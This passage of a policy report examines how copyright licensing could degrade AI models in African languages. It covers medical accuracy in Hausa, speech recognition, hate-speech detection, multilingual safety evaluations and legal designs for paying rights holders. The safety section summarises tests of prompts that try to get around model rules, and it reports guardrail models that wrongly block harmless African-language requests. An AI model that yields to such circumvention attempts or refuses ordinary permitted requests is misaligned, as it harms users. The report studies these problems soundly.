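A licensing rule could do more damage to models' knowledge of local politics, business and court cases. Much of that knowledge comes from newspapers, and the largest ones in countries such as Nigeria and Kenya publish in English. Losing them might reduce a model's knowledge of the country more than losing every page in Yoruba or Luo. In Fan and colleagues' English experiments, copies on other sites reduced the effect of losing news publishers, but a report on a state election in Kano has fewer copies.

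### What losing the copyrighted part might cost

No published experiment appears to have removed the unlicensed part of an African-language corpus and measured how much worse the model became. The closest is Yu and colleagues' comparison of models trained with and without text in 30 languages. Removing all of that text lowered scores by 16.6 points in the five languages they tested. A permission filter would still leave some text, perhaps 3% to 10% of it in Swahili and Yoruba.

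The remaining gain would depend on how quickly extra text becomes less useful. The losses below assume that the powers of 0.3 to 0.5 that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite apply to the 16.6 points.

| Share of the language's text that remains | Share of the gain that remains | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (about what an opt-out filter leaves) | 98–99% | 0.2–0.3 |
| 50% | 71–81% | 3–5 |
| 10% | 32–50% | 8–11 |
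| 5% | 22–41% | 10–13 |
| None | None | 16.6 |

The model with all its text recognised what a user wanted about six times in ten, and the model with none did so about three times in ten. A model with 5% of the text would do so about four times in ten.

These are rough numbers for a small model. They could be too low, since Qwen 3.5 had already learned from web text before the experiment, and a licensing rule would remove some of that text. For a company like Anthropic or Google, they could be too high, because the largest models learn more from a small amount of text. But those models have so far been trained on all the crawled text, and nobody outside the companies knows how well they would do with a twentieth of it.

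The calculation also counts all text equally, but a permission filter would change the mixture. It would keep Wikipedia, old scripture and whatever governments publish freely, and remove most newspapers, magazines and novels. In a similar, small-scale test published in the RAIL proceedings, Gaustad, Eiselen and McKellar used government text in nine South African languages to train software that labels parts of speech, then tested it on school curriculum documents, theses, news, magazines and novels. Accuracy fell significantly for every language and every kind of text. It fell furthest on the novels and curriculum documents, which contained the most words missing from the training text.

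Adding a small amount of the missing data can recover some of the lost competence. *Domain Adaptation in Sequence Labelling* (Gaustad and Eiselen, 2026) compared three ways to adapt sequence-labelling software to a new kind of text in two South African languages, and adding a fairly small amount of labelled text of that kind worked best. If chatbots behave the same way, a developer could recover part of the loss by licensing a few novels and one newspaper archive in each language, but nobody has tested this on a chatbot.

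## What are the consequences for users when a model is weak in their language?

A model trained on little Hausa text will usually still answer questions asked in Hausa. The answer may be wrong, garbled or in another language, and many Hausa speakers cannot try again in English. Researchers have measured these failures in models whose developers mostly used whatever crawled text they could get, so licensing did not cause them. But a licensing requirement that made models weaker in a language would probably make these failures more common.

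### False answers

*FactNet* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o on 2,000 facts, split equally among three groups of languages. GPT-4o got 22.4% of its answers wrong in the best-resourced group, 35.7% in the middle group and 44.1% in the least-resourced group. It declined to answer only 2.1% to 3.5% of the time, so users got hardly any warning. The questions used English names and labels, so the test probably measures which facts the model had learned more than how well it reads small languages.

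Other models show a similar pattern in Europe. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports that models made more unsupported statements in Danish and Icelandic than in English and German, and the most in Icelandic. Part of the difference may come from the method, because software splits Icelandic into more tokens and each token is another chance to record an error.

The choice of chatbot matters much more to a Yoruba speaker than to an English speaker. In Afolabi and colleagues' test on Nigerian statistics, the best of the six large models got 29% right in English and the worst got 15%. In Yoruba, the best got 24% and the worst got 2%.

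### Medical questions in Hausa

In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis and tested six models on them in English and Hausa. In one question, a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and asks whether to stop treatment. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early can make the disease resistant to drugs.

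Five of the models were small enough to run offline on an ordinary computer, and the sixth was a large Google model accessed over the internet. Two fluent Hausa speakers independently scored 128 responses against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. Correct answers earned 2 points, vague ones 1, and wrong or unintelligible ones 0, while harmful answers lost a point.

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
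| Average score, five small models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Average score, large model | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Harmful answers, small models | 5% | 25% or 38% |
| Harmful answers, large model | None | None |

There are two figures for harm in Hausa because the raters disagreed about garbled or evasive answers to emergencies. One rater usually counted them as harmful, because a parent who gets no clear instruction may not take a sick child to hospital, but the other usually did not. Gabriel and colleagues then settled on a single rule, which lowered the rate from 38% to 25%.

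The description of the small models as harmful on average in Hausa overstates the result. A score of −0.03 is about what a model would get by never giving a useful answer, and the second rater's average was 0.18. Some failures were also easy to notice. One model its developer had adapted for medicine returned nothing for most Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1 8B answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili. Fluent, confident errors are more dangerous because a person who doesn't know the right treatment can't recognise them.

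The test is small, and one Hausa question used a Yoruba word for a herbal remedy, which seems to have confused the models. Several of the small models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, the difference between the small models and the large one is too big for these flaws to explain. The large model's answers show that a chatbot can give sound medical advice in Hausa.

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports broader medical tests of 56 models, including multiple-choice questions in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. But choosing from listed answers is easier than advising a patient, and it can't show whether a model would suggest a dangerous treatment unprompted.

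### Speech recognition

Many people would rather talk to a phone than type, especially in a language that they rarely write. Engineers measure how well software transcribes speech with the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number the speaker said. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

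*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 systems on transcribing about 79 hours of English, nearly all from speakers with African accents. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 has a 2% error rate on LibriSpeech, a standard test made from English audiobooks, but it got more than a quarter of the words wrong when people with African accents read aloud.

| System | Reading aloud | Simulated medical consultations in Nigeria | Names, numbers and commands |
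|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 26.5% | 31.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe (OpenAI) | 24.7% | 30.8% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 26.5% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 28.4% | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| Sahara V2 (Intron Health) | 11.8% | 18.1% | 11.7% |

In a clinic or a bank, errors in names and numbers are the most serious, because a wrong dose or account number matters more than a missing "the". Intron Health's system did far better than the others, but the company ran the test and made several of the sets of recordings used in it, so the system's lead is probably smaller on other tests. The result still suggests that training on African voices removes much of the gap.

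Error rates are much higher in African languages themselves. Diack and colleagues gave three speech models extra training on WAXAL and tested them before and after on FLEURS, a separate collection of recordings. The table shows two of the three models. For one of them, Meta's MMS, it gives only the score from before the extra training, because MMS did worse afterward in all five languages.

| Language | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper after training on WAXAL | MMS (Meta) |
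|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 83% | 28% | 15% |
| Amharic | 138% | 116% | 30% |
| Luganda | 103% | 54% | 38% |
| Fula | 90% | 54% | 49% |
| Oromo | 101% | 63% | 64% |

Whisper is useless in these languages without extra training, but Meta's MMS transcribes Lingala well enough for many purposes. MMS may have an advantage because its training data probably included other recordings from FLEURS, the source of the test recordings.

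Word error rates also exaggerate the problem in languages with long words, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. MMS got 38% of Luganda words wrong but only 8% of the letters, and a Luganda speaker could probably read much of that transcript. However, most tests use people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than conversation. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) addresses this with a test of spontaneous speech in 20 African languages.

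### Hate speech

Social media companies use software to find hate speech, and its accuracy varies widely among African languages. *AfriHate* (2025) presents posts in 15 languages that native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. Researchers measure the software's accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the software catches most posts of a given kind and rarely mislabels others. GPT-4o averaged 61.9 without examples and 70.8 with 20 examples, while a much smaller model trained on the labelled posts averaged 78.2.

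*AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) gives results for each language from an earlier version of that smaller model. The researchers also tried training the model on more social media text before teaching it to recognise hate speech.

| Language | F1 score | F1 score after training on more social media text |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| Hausa | 81.6 | 80.8 |
| Amharic | 73.5 | 78.6 |
| Yoruba | 53.4 | 77.9 |
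| Tigrinya | 50.2 | 55.9 |
| Twi | 46.9 | 48.4 |

The extra text from social media hardly changed most scores but raised the Yoruba score by more than 24 points. People usually own the posts they write, so a developer that needed a licence for each one would probably go without this text, unless the platform's terms of use already covered it.

Weak software matters because human moderators can read only a small share of posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that about half of hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that software rated most suspicious. At that rate, moderators on a network with a million posts a day would have to read 32,000 to find half the hate speech. If worse software meant they had to read 10% of posts, they would have to read 100,000.

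Better software would still need enough staff to use it. In the same study's simulation, the reported number of moderators could noticeably reduce exposure to hate speech in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. Spanish has plenty of training text, so a platform's spending decisions can leave a language unprotected even when data is abundant.

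The consequences can be severe. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Meta's systems failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, and that its algorithms spread those posts further (cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026). Nobody knows how many of the posts a better classifier would have caught, or whether Meta would have acted on them.

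### Refusals and harmful answers

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with crimes or violence. Most of that training is in English, and refusals have often been less reliable in other languages.

Government AI safety institutes jointly tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including Swahili. Singapore led the exercise, which used over 6,000 newly translated prompts about subjects such as privacy and violent crime (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable.

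On average across the ten languages, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not say which model was which. Both models stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English results in every language. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points, and at least one gave acceptable answers only about half the time when prompts tried to get around its rules. Results on those prompts were similar in Japanese and Korean, so the weakness isn't limited to languages with little text.

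Kenya's institute judged the Swahili answers and found problems unrelated to dangerous requests. Some answers were in English, and others repeated the question. One answer to a question about what to do about a hacked online tax account gave instructions for viewing the account's transactions.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya did not choose the test's models, define its measures or repeat it, and had no documented right to do so. The test ran each prompt only once in most languages, and the models it used are now old.

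A later joint exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) includes another Kenyan section on Swahili from that exercise, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) warns that readers might wrongly conclude from this section that models' general safety in Swahili has been properly tested. Swahili was also one of the three languages in which AI judges disagreed most with human judges, which is a practical problem because testers increasingly use AI judges to save money.

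Newer models have narrowed the gap between English and African languages in refusing harmful requests. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-3.5 refused 56% of these requests in English and 18% in African languages, compared with 79% and 61% for GPT-4o and 91% and 83% for GPT-5.2. The gap therefore fell from about 38 percentage points to about 8. Progress is uneven, though. *LSR* (2026) reports refusal rates of about 90% in English but between 35% and 55% in four West African languages.

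The most detailed recent comparison is *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), whose dataset has about 1,000 test prompts in each of ten African languages, half of them harmless. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored ten models' answers for safety and language quality.

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
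| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 67.4 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The best model is nearly as safe in African languages as in English, but the small open models are much less safe. The judge comes from the same company as the best model, which may have raised that model's score a little but can't explain differences this large.

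These results reflect both a model's safety and its skill in the language. Azime and colleagues found that weak models often failed to help with dangerous requests only because their answers were broken or off topic. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would make such a model look safe. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that Llama 3.1 8B reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not do so in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all. The researchers left those prompts out of their safety results.

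Weak filters can also block harmless requests. Some companies run a separate "guardrail" model that screens each message before it reaches the chatbot. Several of these models flagged safe African-language prompts as unsafe, so a person with an ordinary question might get no answer. Others failed to flag dangerous prompts.

A small model may be enough to fix this part of the problem. Azime and colleagues trained a guardrail with 270 million parameters that competed with models up to 30 times larger. However, an AI model wrote both the training and test prompts, and software translated them before people checked the results. Real messages, with slang and mixed languages, may be harder to classify.

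Nobody can yet run tests like these for most African languages. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* places only 57 languages and Nigerian Pidgin above its lowest category of readiness.

### The extra work that users do

People often work around a chatbot's weaknesses by rephrasing a question or checking the answer elsewhere. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) is named for this burden, which arises when AI does not fit the conditions in which people use it. The researchers surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria and could classify the answers of 385.

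| Kind of burden | Examples | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | The AI misunderstands an accent or dialect, or assumes Western customs | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | Slow connections, costly mobile data, old phones | 43.1% |
| Epistemic | Made-up sources, or answers that are wrong for the user's country | 33.8% |
| Interaction | Having to learn special ways of writing prompts, or to repeat lost context | 14.0% |

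The shares add up to 143%, so users reported about 1.4 kinds of burden on average. More text in African languages could reduce the cultural and epistemic burdens but would not speed up a slow connection, so a licensing rule would affect only some of the burdens these users reported.

Among users who reported epistemic problems, 91.5% said they checked answers, compared with 80.8% of other users. People with more kinds of burden also said they consulted more sources, but the correlation was very weak (0.147). Both findings rely on self-reports, and people tend to overstate how carefully they check things.

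The survey reached only people who already use AI, so it missed anyone who gave up because a chatbot could not understand them. It also doesn't show how much time the extra work takes, since someone who rewrites one question a month counts the same as someone who rewrites every question.

### How many people use AI at all

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) compared AI use in 147 countries, using the company's estimates of the share of each country's working-age population that uses AI. In 2025 the share was 9.9% in countries whose main language is low-resource and 21.3% in the rest.

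Most of that difference has other causes, since the first group is also poorer. After the researchers controlled for income per person, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population, the gap shrank from 11.4 points to 2.1. They estimate that 12.1% of people in the low-resource countries would use AI if language were not an obstacle, instead of 10.0%, an increase of about a fifth. In a country with 20 million working-age adults, that would be 420,000 more users.

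The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the four statistical methods used gave intervals that just include zero. Few countries with well-resourced languages resemble the low-resource group in income and internet access, so after weighting, the comparison is based on the equivalent of about 21 countries.

Classifying whole countries by one language also causes errors. The researchers count Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language, though many people there speak little French. Benin is in the high-resource group and Côte d'Ivoire in the low-resource group, although French is the official language of both. Errors like these probably make the measured gap too small, since they count people who lack good AI in their own language as high-resource. When the researchers classified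 countries in other ways, they found similar or larger gaps.

A cross-country regression can show that a gap remains after accounting for the factors in the model, but not what causes it. Literacy is the most obvious omission. A country where fewer adults can read will probably publish less text and also have fewer chatbot users, even if the chatbots are excellent. Mobile data prices and whether AI companies market their products there could also matter.

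Misra and colleagues don't measure how well any model performs in any language, so their conclusion that the only solution is to build better training datasets goes beyond their evidence. A more convincing test would track usage in a country before and after a major model improves sharply in its language, and compare it with usage in similar countries whose languages the model did not get better at. Misra and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025 and found no clear change in the gap, but one year is too short to tell.

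### Does low use limit the harm?

One could argue that weak models do little damage because people stop using them. Someone who gets nonsense in Luo, for example, will go back to asking a neighbour.

Lower use appears to offset only a small part of the harm. If language accounts for the whole adoption gap that Misra and colleagues estimate, it reduces users by about 17%. In the Hausa medical test, the share of harmful answers from small models rose from 5% to at least 25%. If 17% fewer people asked the same questions, they would still receive about four times as many harmful answers. Use would have to fall by 80% to cancel the increase. These figures come from different models and populations, so the calculation is only illustrative.

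How much harm an answer does also depends on what other help a person can get. Gabriel and colleagues argue that where clinicians are scarce and the internet is unreliable, people rely on the small local models that did worst. This is plausible, but their study did not measure who uses which model. Anyone with a working connection can often use a stronger chatbot for free. However, 43% of users in Kenya and Nigeria reported infrastructural problems, which suggests that a connection is not always available.

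People who can reach a strong model lose out by not using it. The large model gave no harmful answers in Hausa and scored 1.75 out of 2, so a parent who lives hours from a clinic would probably be better off asking it than asking nobody. The same may be true for a tenant without a lawyer or a pupil without a teacher, though the Hausa test covered only medicine. A licensing requirement that made strong models worse in Hausa could therefore harm people both by making some answers dangerous and by driving away those who would have received good ones.

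Avoiding chatbots also doesn't protect people from AI that others use. A patient doesn't choose the software that transcribes her consultation, and a family that has never used a chatbot can still be targeted by posts that a platform's software failed to flag.

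## Which legal designs could pay rights holders without excluding small languages?

A licensing requirement is hard on small languages mainly because a developer has to find the owner of each text before using it. Several other designs remove that step, and some still pay owners. The table compares them, assuming each works as its supporters intend.

| Design | Must the developer find the owner? | Who gets the money? | Does small-language text stay in the corpus? | Can a community refuse? | What institutions does it need? |
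|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing-based regime | Yes, for every work | Owners who sign | Mostly no, unless one owner holds a lot of it | Only if it owns the copyright | Registers, contracts and courts |
| Opt-out regime | No | Nobody, unless an owner objects and then sells | Yes, until owners object | Only if it owns the copyright and knows how to object | A reliable way to record objections |
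| Research exception | No | Nobody | Yes for universities, no for companies | No | Very few |
| Exception that covers companies | No | Nobody | Yes | No | Very few |
| Statutory licence | No | Owners who register | Yes | No | A body that sets rates, a register and a collecting society |
| Extended collective licence | No | A society's members, and others who come forward | Yes, if the society represents that language's writers | Owners can withdraw their works | A representative society and a regulator |
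| Public purchase or funding | The state does it, or pays for new text | Sellers, writers and speakers | Yes, and the amount grows | Yes, by not taking part | A budget and a body that chooses what to buy |

The designs would treat a hypothetical newspaper archive differently. Suppose a Hausa weekly in Kano ran from 1975 until it closed in 1998. At eight pages an issue and 1,000 words a page, it published about 10 million words, or roughly 3% of the amount of Hausa in WURA and MADLAD-400 combined. The only full set is on paper in a university library. The publisher dissolved without recording who took over its copyright, and freelancers and readers wrote part of every issue.

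A developer who needs permission has nobody to ask for it. Nigerian copyright in a company's work lasts 70 years from publication, so even the oldest issues stay protected until the end of 2045. Under a licensing requirement, careful developers would leave the whole archive out of their training data until then.

### Research and text-mining exceptions

A copyright exception would let a researcher copy the archive without asking anyone. The EU's exception for research organisations covers only scientific research, while Singapore's covers companies too. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from an Indian government committee, sets out Singapore's conditions. The developer must have lawful access to the work and may copy it only for data analysis. Owners cannot opt out, and contracts cannot override the exception. The developer may share copies only to let someone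 verify the results or to collaborate on related research.

The limit on sharing would hurt low-resource languages in particular, because their researchers depend on one another's datasets. Under a rule like Singapore's, a university in Kano could train a Hausa model on the newspaper but couldn't publish the scanned text, so the next group would have to scan the 9,600 pages again. An African version of the exception would need to let non-profit researchers share what they copy.

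African scholars have a further reason for wanting exceptions. Which country's copyright law applies depends on where the copying happens. A company that copies a Hausa news site onto servers in Singapore can rely on Singapore's exception, while a lecturer in Kano who copies the same pages onto her laptop has to comply with Nigerian law. Nigeria's stricter rule therefore restricts the lecturer without protecting the Nigerian publisher from the company.

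This seems like a strong argument for exceptions that cover at least local researchers, but it applies mostly to text that is already online. Someone has to scan the Kano newspaper in Nigeria, so Nigerian law covers the first copy no matter who wants it.

Cashdan and the researchers he works with suggest deciding whether a use should be free, paid or subject to permission by looking at the kind of work, who wants it and for what purpose. Publicly funded science would be the easiest to use, and songs and films the most restricted. An old newspaper falls somewhere between, so a university might use it for free to build a health tool while a company paid. Okorie adds that data researchers who use copyrighted material without a licence, and end up with copyright in the results, should make those results openly available with reasonable safeguards.

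Copyright exceptions leave rights holders unpaid, and limiting them to universities doesn't fully solve this, because a company could fund a university to build a Hausa model and then use it. A law could require payment once anyone sells a product based on the research, but a regulator would have to trace where the model came from.

### The law in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya

Most African copyright laws do not directly regulate text mining or AI training, according to *Generative AI and Copyright*, an overview by the South African lawyer Sibidla. Researchers in the three countries have to rely on fair dealing.

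South Africa has been trying to replace its Copyright Act of 1978 for more than a decade. Parliament passed an amendment bill in March 2019, but President Cyril Ramaphosa sent it back because he doubted it was constitutional. Parliament returned a revised bill in February 2024, and Ramaphosa referred it to the Constitutional Court that October. The bill would replace fair dealing, which covers a fixed list of purposes, with a more flexible fair use rule.

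On 26 June 2026, the Constitutional Court of South Africa upheld fair use and an exception for non-commercial use by libraries, archives and museums, according to its *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026). The majority struck down the broadest exceptions for copying in education, finding that they made copyright owners bear a cost that the state should pay.

The president cannot sign the bill until Parliament fixes that defect, according to Adams & Adams' *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark but Incomplete Copyright Ruling* (2026). In October 2026 the trade minister, Parks Tau, was still waiting for the bill to become law (Broughton, *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries*, 2026). The 1978 Act therefore still applies.

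Lawyers will disagree about whether the new fair use rule would cover AI training. Adams & Adams, a law firm that acted for a friend of the court in the case, thinks the judgment effectively rules out mass copying for commercial systems whose output competes with the originals. The firm notes that the court treated harm to the original's market as a mandatory limit, and did not read the words "such as", which introduce the bill's list of purposes, as permitting every use.

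A university that builds software to translate Zulu news would be in a better position, because research is one of the listed purposes and the software does not replace a newspaper. *Constitutional Court Judgement on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa* (2026) also lists flexibility and adaptability among the qualities that the majority valued in fair use. The case did not concern AI, and the court confined its findings to the president's objections, so a later court could rule either way. The music society SAMRO (2026) fears the extensive litigation that fair use has caused elsewhere. That risk also matters for small projects, since a university's lawyers may refuse to approve a use that no court has tested.

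Two other parts of the bill would affect old text. Authors would have a right to share in royalties even after assigning their copyright, according to the law firm Spoor & Fisher. The court did not rule on that right because of procedural defects in the president's referral. The bill would also limit how long an assignment lasts, which Adams & Adams says would leave 25 years to exploit a work. Both changes favour authors over publishers. But if copyright returned to authors after 25 years, a developer who wanted old Zulu novels could no longer license a publisher's whole list with one contract.

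The government could also deal with AI training separately. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that members of a parliamentary committee were considering a dedicated AI law in November 2026, when officials redrafting the national AI policy told the committee that they had no mandate to brief it.

Nigeria's Copyright Act of 2022 is more flexible than South Africa's current law. It allows fair dealing for purposes "such as" private use, non-commercial research, criticism and news reporting, and courts weigh factors much like those in American fair use. A university in Kano would have a good argument for mining the Hausa newspaper for research. A company selling a chatbot would have a much weaker one, though it could still argue that the open-ended list covers its use.

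Kenya's Copyright Act of 2001 allows fair dealing for scientific research, private use, criticism or review, and news reporting, but has no separate provision for text mining. University research into Luo speech recognition probably counts as scientific research. It is less clear whether a Nairobi start-up could rely on the same exception.

India's committee decided against extending fair dealing to AI training. Under fair dealing, whoever uses a work has to prove that the use was fair, and a court weighs the facts of each case, so developers would remain uncertain whether their training was legal. Researchers in all three African countries already face this uncertainty.

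### India's mandatory licence

The Indian committee, which the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) set up in April 2025, proposed a statutory licence instead. Developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from AI systems trained on such works. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it.

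Under India's proposal, a new non-profit body would collect developers' payments and divide them among existing societies, one for each class of work. Those societies would pay their members and anyone else who registered a work. According to The Week's *India proposes a solution to the global AI content copyright dilemma* (2025), developers would owe nothing until they commercialised a system, but would then have to pay for past training as well.

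The committee's reasons for rejecting other designs apply to small languages. It thought a developer could not negotiate with possibly a billion owners, and that gaps in the licensed data would make models worse and more biased. It cited a warning in a study for the European Parliament that voluntary licensing could leave works with less commercial visibility unlicensed. The committee also rejected opt-outs, because small creators often don't know how to object and cannot tell whether a developer has ignored their objections.

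Charging developers a percentage of their revenue has a big advantage for small languages, because adding another newspaper does not increase the fee. A developer would therefore use any text worth more than the cost of copying and cleaning it. If it had to pay for each work, it would still leave out the least valuable ones.

However, the percentage could push a developer to avoid a country's text completely. *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation at an Indian law school, warns of this because the royalty would apply to worldwide revenue. The problem would be much worse for a smaller country. Suppose Kenya charged 1%, and a company earned $10 billion worldwide, including $20 million in Kenya. A charge on worldwide revenue would be $100 million, almost certainly more than all Kenyan text is worth to the company. A charge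 on Kenyan revenue would be $200,000.

The centre also notes that India's Copyright Act applies only to copying in India, so a company that trained its model abroad could sell it to Indians and owe rights holders nothing. Britain has already had this problem. Sibidla notes that the High Court dismissed some of Getty Images' claims against Stability AI because there was too little evidence that the relevant acts took place in Britain.

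Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, thinks the proposal is really a tax on AI developers and that the government should perhaps call it one. He means this as a criticism, since no Indian court has decided that training infringes copyright, and a licence makes little sense for something that may already be lawful. But a tax on sales to local customers would cover models trained abroad, because it doesn't depend on where the copying happened.

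Technology and content industry groups both object to the proposal. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, had members on the committee and dissented. It wants a text-mining exception for commercial and non-commercial use, with opt-outs for rights holders. Takshashila (2026), an Indian think tank, supports a similar exception for public web pages, along with commercial licences for private datasets. The content industry's representatives unanimously told the committee that they wanted voluntary licensing. Creative First, which represents creative businesses, objects that the licence would force creators to give up control of their work, and it expects the fees to stifle start-ups.

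Some details also need work. Scaria asks whether someone who subscribes to a database for personal reading has "lawful access" for AI training. The Cyril Shroff Centre expects some owners to put their work behind paywalls to keep it out of training, which would make it harder for the public to read. As of May 2026, the committee had not yet published the second part of its paper, which will cover what AI systems produce. The licence will have no legal force unless India's Parliament amends the Copyright Act.

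### Dividing the money among languages

The Indian proposal assigns one society to each class of work, so a single society would receive the money for literary works in every Indian language and write its own rules for dividing it.

Paying by the amount of text would be simple but would give rights holders in small languages almost nothing. Suppose a collecting society divided $100 million according to the number of tokens in FineWeb and FineWeb2, which together hold about 22 trillion. Writers and publishers of Swahili would share about $5,000, and those of Yoruba about $400. Checking who wrote what would cost far more than these payments.

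A society could instead reserve part of the money for small languages. If it set aside 5% and divided it equally among 100 languages, each would get $50,000. English-language publishers would lose 5% of their income from the scheme. The reserve is easier to defend if an extra token of Yoruba improves a model more than an extra token of English does.

Registration also affects who benefits. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* points out that the annual payments would go only to registered works. Large publishers have staff to register their books, but a poet who writes in Santali, a language of eastern India, may never hear of the scheme. The Cyril Shroff Centre doubts that societies could verify authorship for so many works, and it expects that splitting the money equally among everyone who registered would leave each with a negligible payment. Scaria predicts that only large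 owners, such as music labels and major publishers, will gain. The committee published no revenue estimates that could test his prediction, but it fits the deals signed so far, which have favoured large owners.

Under a licence like India's, a developer could use the Kano newspaper as soon as the library gave it access. The library could charge for access and scanning, and that money might be the only payment anyone in Kano received. If nobody registered the newspaper, its royalties would stay with the society or go to other members. A better rule would eventually spend unclaimed royalties on Hausa text.

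### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies was still considering it in 2025. That year, Carolina Miranda of the culture ministry said the government wanted creators to be paid when developers train on their work. She said non-profit scientific research would be exempt, according to Cashdan.

The Senate's version would let owners forbid the use of their works, unlike a statutory licence such as India's. It is closer to an opt-out regime in which commercial developers also have to pay. Owners could negotiate fees directly or through associations, so a developer would still have to deal with many small owners, and dropping their text might again be cheaper.

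The research exemption is close to what African scholars want for their own countries, but the payment rules are less helpful to African writers. Under the Senate's version, foreign owners get paid only if their country offers Brazilian owners similar protection. The heirs of the Kano newspaper would get nothing from a Brazilian developer unless Nigeria passed a comparable law.

### Licences that extend to non-members

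An extended collective licence starts with a licensing agreement between a user and a collecting society. If the society represents a substantial share of the rights holders in its field, the law extends the agreement to similar works by rights holders who never joined. They can claim payment from the society and can usually withdraw their works.

The Nordic countries have used this method since the 1960s. Norway's national library used it to put nearly all Norwegian books published before 2001 online for readers in the country, including books whose rights holders would have been impossible to find. Norwegian has only about five million speakers, so the method can work for a fairly small language. But Norway also has well-organised publishers and authors who trust their collecting society.

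Under extended licensing, unlike India's proposal, the collecting society negotiates the price and can refuse to license works, even if that keeps a language out of a model.

The American law professors Sag, Samuelson and Sprigman have questioned whether licensing can work for AI training at all. In comments to the US Copyright Office, cited in the DPIIT paper, they argued that measuring how much each work contributes to a model's output would be very hard, and that licensing would favour established companies, which could train new models partly on text generated by their old ones.

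Paying a fixed sum for each language would avoid measuring contributions, but it would be somewhat unfair. The concern about established companies applies most to individually negotiated deals. A society that had to offer every developer the same terms would give a Nigerian start-up access to the same text as OpenAI, though OpenAI could still use what it had already collected. The Indian committee also considered extended licensing, and a majority concluded that its traditional form had significant problems.

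In Africa the main obstacle is representation. Nigeria's 2022 Copyright Act already lets a society's licences be extended to non-members, and the country has a society for books and the press, REPRONIG. If its members were mostly English-language publishers in Lagos, they would set the terms for a Hausa newspaper whose heirs had never heard of them. A regulator could prevent this by extending the licence to Hausa works only after enough Hausa writers and publishers had joined. Kenya's experience suggests the regulator would also need accurate membership lists first.

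With such a society, the licence would cover the Kano archive without a search for its owners. An heir who turned up later could claim the fees or withdraw the newspaper from future licences. Withdrawal would not remove the text from models already trained on it.

### How a community could refuse

Copyright lets the owner of a work refuse its use, but a language community rarely owns much of what has been written in its language. Communities have better control over material they have not published. A statutory licence like India's covers only works the developer has lawful access to, so it wouldn't force a family to hand over tapes of a private ritual.

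Kenya's 2016 law on traditional knowledge and cultural expressions requires outsiders to get a community's consent before exploiting its stories, songs and rituals. Nigeria also protects folklore, but a state commission authorises commercial use, so the community may have no say. An AI exception or statutory licence that overrode these laws would remove the strongest right of refusal that some communities have. Lawmakers could avoid this by excluding protected cultural expressions from the exception or licence.

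A limited right of refusal need not remove much training data. The Cyril Shroff Centre suggests that an opt-out within a statutory licence would remove less material than an opt-out from a free exception, because owners who left would give up their royalties. That should hold for newspapers and novels, but a small royalty probably won't sway people who want to protect a ritual or a family recording, and there is no good reason to pressure them.

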